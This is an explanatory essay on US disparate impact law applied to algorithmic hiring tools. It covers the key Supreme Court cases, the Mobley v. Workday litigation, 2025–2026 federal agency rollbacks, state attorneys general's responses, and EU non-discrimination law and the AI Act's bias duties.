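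In 1971 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company, holding that Title VII covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The Court compared such practices to the offer of milk to the stork and the fox in Aesop's fable, where both animals get the same milk in the same dish but only one can drink from it. The Court didn't require employers to hire equal shares of each group, and it allowed them to keep tests related to job performance.

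The Justice Department now reads the case more narrowly. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government, points out that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. It also treats the fable as a story about malice, since the host knew that the guest couldn't drink. These are good reasons to doubt that Duke Power was innocent. But the Court accepted the finding of innocence and still ruled against the company, because Congress had been concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

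The Constitution permits more neutral rules than Title VII does. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a written test for police recruits, the Court held that a neutral law doesn't violate equal protection just because it affects more people of one race than of another. The challenger has to show a discriminatory purpose. So the same test could satisfy the Constitution and violate Title VII.

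### The three steps of a claim

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for jobs at a call centre. A model trained on records of past staff predicts who will stay for at least a year, and it picks 300 of the white applicants and 180 of the Black applicants for interview. The model takes points off for a long commute, and most Black residents of the city live far from the office. A disparate impact claim would have three steps.

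**Disparity.** The rejected applicants must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. Black applicants pass at 60% of the white rate (18% against 30%). Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a rate below 80% of the highest group's generally counts as evidence of an adverse impact. Pointing out that most of the call centre's staff are white would not be enough. *Wards Cove* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon company whose staff were mostly white in one set of jobs and mostly nonwhite in another. The Supreme Court said that such figures don't show which hiring practice is responsible. Here the applicants can name the practice, which is the model's screening.

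The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The call centre could compare old scores with what happened to the people it hired. If 70% of high scorers stayed for a year and only 50% of low scorers did, the model predicts something the employer has reason to care about. But such a study would not detect label bias, for example if the model predicted ratings from supervisors who marked Black staff down.

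Even if the employer succeeds, the applicants win if they show that it refuses to adopt a **less discriminatory alternative**, which is an equally effective practice with less impact. Suppose another version of the model uses applicants' answers about how they would get to an early shift instead of the distance to their homes. This version predicts just as well and picks 260 white and 220 Black applicants, so the Black pass rate rises to 85% of the white one. The employer would lose if it refused to switch to this version.

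The last two steps closely resemble the middle definition of harmful bias, under which a disadvantage is harmful bias only if no legitimate purpose requires it. Title VII is narrower because it covers only employment and a short list of traits. Within those limits, an employer can break the law by using a harmfully biased system, even if the employer applies it uniformly and means well.

Who has to prove what at the second step matters a great deal for learned models. *Wards Cove* required the employer only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and left the applicants to persuade the court that it was inadequate. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress moved the burden of persuasion to the employer. If nobody can show whether a model's scores relate to the job, the employer now loses, where under *Wards Cove* it would have won.

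### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is suing Workday, whose software many employers use to sort job applications. According to HR Dive, he is suing under Title VII and the federal laws against age and disability discrimination. The age claim has advanced furthest. In May 2025 the court let Mobley invite other applicants to join him in a nationwide collective action. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reports that Workday told the court its system had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue.

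Mobley claims that the tools rely on biased training data. Workday objected that the applicants' cases were too different to combine, because a tool's effect could vary between employers, for instance if it trained on each employer's own staff. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the court disagreed, finding that Mobley had adequately alleged one unified policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The court also found that applicants with different qualifications could share one injury, the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms. The use of one system for everyone, which a defender of P would cite as evidence of fairness, helped the plaintiffs here because it let them challenge millions of decisions at once.

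Workday argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have said the same, but the trial judge allowed the claims. Bussing concludes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the March 6 order changed little. According to the case list in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge also kept the claims under California law in June and refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate.

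### The federal retreat

In April 2024, federal agencies jointly announced that existing discrimination law applied to automated systems. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) lists datasets that "incorporate historical bias" among the possible sources of unlawful discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, backed Mobley when he opposed Workday's motion to dismiss the case. It cited its own guidance on hiring software. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the EEOC later deleted that guidance.

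On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. Its aim, in words that Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes, is to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Federal agencies have since acted on it:

- **Justice Department.** In December 2025 it removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. On June 9, 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel advised that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional.
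- **Transportation Department.** In June 2026 it rescinded its own rule. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that the department's regulations now "prohibit only intentional discrimination".
- **Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.** According to PRIA (2026), a service that tracks federal rules, the bureau's final rule says that the main law against discrimination in lending doesn't allow disparate impact claims. It took effect on July 21, 2026.
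- **Federal Trade Commission (FTC).** On August 7, 2026, it announced that it would stop bringing such claims, though Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* says it will still pursue disparate treatment in lending. The FTC also agreed to relax some obligations from past settlements with car dealers.
- **EEOC.** It sent its plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review in the autumn, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the commission has now approved the final rule. The vote was 2–1 on December 8, and the four-fifths rule goes too, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*.

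These steps change what federal agencies do, but they don't repeal the statutes. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end claims by private plaintiffs or claims under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. The opinion also expressly doesn't address age discrimination, the basis of the claim on which Mobley has got furthest. A footnote in the FTC's *Disparate Impact Policy Statement* says the statement doesn't override federal, state or local law.

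In lending, the agencies' new position conflicts with court rulings. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* quotes Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, as saying in 2024 that every district and appellate court to consider the question had accepted disparate impact claims under the lending statute.

### Does liability for effects push employers to count by race?

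The government's main argument is that liability for effects alone gives employers a reason to discriminate by race. The Office of Legal Counsel says that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer who can be liable for those effects will watch the racial results of its decisions and adjust them to avoid lawsuits. On this view, the government would then be causing discrimination that the Constitution forbids it to practise.

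The leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, used a written exam to choose whom to promote, and white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and firefighters who had passed lost their chance of promotion. The Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that an employer may not take a race-based step like this without strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and that New Haven had no such evidence.

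The call centre would face similar pressure. It could reach the four-fifths mark quickly and cheaply by lowering the cut-off for Black applicants until 60 more passed, but that would be disparate treatment. The lawful course is to prove that the model works, which can be expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements in the 1978 guidelines for a study that compares test scores with job performance. An employer without a statistician might well prefer to adjust the cut-off quietly, though one city's fire department is little evidence of how many do.

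The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact claims only as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. On its reading each step becomes harder for applicants:

| Step | The 1978 guidelines | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Disparity** | If the whole selection process has an adverse impact, the employer looks for the part responsible | Applicants must prove that a specific practice caused the disparity |
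| **Job-relatedness** | The employer validates the practice with a formal study | Courts presume that tests and qualifications are job-related; a practice need only be a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose |
| **Alternative** | The employer looks for suitable alternatives as part of its study | Applicants must prove that an alternative is equally effective, including in cost, and lose if that is reasonably debatable |

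The call centre would probably win at the second step, since it is reasonable to want staff who stay and plausible that a long commute makes people leave. Almost any feature a learning algorithm picks will have some plausible connection with the job. A plausibility test would therefore seldom catch a model that learned from biased records, though it might catch a company that made up its criteria.

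In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general replied in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that civil rights laws forbid practices that discriminate in intent or effect, but that only *unjustified* effects are unlawful. Employers may use a rule that excludes more of one group if their business needs the rule. The attorneys general add that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite a law that Congress passed. Colorado did not sign the guidance. It had passed its own law on "algorithmic discrimination" in 2024, covering effects as well as treatment, but its legislature postponed that law in 2025 before it took effect.

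*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) gives an example from 2021, when Burrows chaired the EEOC. The agency won relief for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire as drivers because of a test. Some of the women had already done the work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to it. The remedy for a useless test is to stop using it, which doesn't require counting by race. Burrows also says the law protects workers of every race, and the Office of Legal Counsel agrees.

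Disparate impact law lets an employer keep a test if it has a good reason for using it, which answers the charge that the law is a quota in disguise. This is a weaker answer to the argument about incentives, because an employer may have a good reason but be unable to afford to prove it. One remedy would be to simplify the proof for small employers while still requiring them to have a reason.

The government's argument also creates a problem for employers who try to improve their models. The Office of Legal Counsel says that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Suppose two call centres replace the commute measure with the question about early shifts, one because the old measure was crude and the other because too few Black applicants were passing. Their models are now identical, but on this view only the first call centre has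 acted lawfully. Yet the Office of Legal Counsel also says that refusing an equally good alternative with less impact is evidence of discrimination. An employer who noticed the alternative only because of the racial gap would therefore have reason to worry whether it adopted the alternative or refused it.

The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional. In *Ricci*, Justice Scalia wrote that the Court was merely postponing "the evil day" when it would have to. In 2015 the Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but warned that they need safeguards to keep defendants from resorting to quotas. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) it limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel would extend that reasoning to employment. Burrows replies that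 *Callais* was about drawing a voting district by race, which has little in common with a race-neutral employment law.

### European law

European Union law also has two categories, but divides them differently. Meding explains in *It's complicated* (2025) that direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on a protected ground, and that it doesn't require intent. Using a model that marks down women's résumés could therefore be direct discrimination even if nobody at the company knew it did so. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A company can justify this by showing that it had a legitimate aim and used appropriate means.

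The EU's AI Act adds duties to address bias before anyone has a complaint. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or damage fundamental rights. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, for some high-risk systems and until August 2, 2028, for others. Hiring and credit systems fall under the earlier date.

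The Act doesn't define "bias", and Meding thinks its focus on data tends to leave out bias from other sources, such as the design of an algorithm. For example, the health software that ranked patients by cost used accurate cost records, so a provider that checked only for errors or missing groups might have found nothing wrong. The Act regulates biased outputs directly only for systems that keep learning after they go on the market, where outputs can become new training data. People harmed by biased outputs from other systems still have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

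The Act does let providers of high-risk systems process some kinds of sensitive personal data, which data protection law otherwise restricts, to find and correct bias. The EEOC, by contrast, voted on December 8 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their staff each year. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) quotes the dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove." The chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies have used the figures to favour some groups, and that the EEOC can still subpoena data during an investigation. But investigators have often used these reports to decide which companies to investigate.

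### Who has to justify a disparity?

Nobody in the American dispute defends P as first stated. The Office of Legal Counsel would still hold an employer liable for a uniform rule if the employer chose it to exclude a group, or if the rule had no plausible connection with the job. The Office treats a rule as neutral if the reasons for adopting it are neutral. Under *Griggs*, neutral reasons aren't enough, and a court must also consider how the rule affects different groups. The two approaches give different results when a well-meaning employer uses a model that is plausibly connected with the job but excludes more of one group than it needs to. Models trained on biased data will often fit this description.

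They also differ over who should lose when nobody knows whether a disparity is justified. Someone who thinks fairness depends on effects could still want applicants to carry the burden of proof, because lawsuits are expensive and most employers are honest. Someone who thinks a uniform rule is normally fair could still want the employer to carry it, because the employer has the model and the records and the applicant doesn't. A court has to put the burden on somebody, so its verdict can be wrong about whether the model is fair. The call centre could lose with a fair model because it kept poor records, or win with an unfair one because no applicant could find out how it worked.
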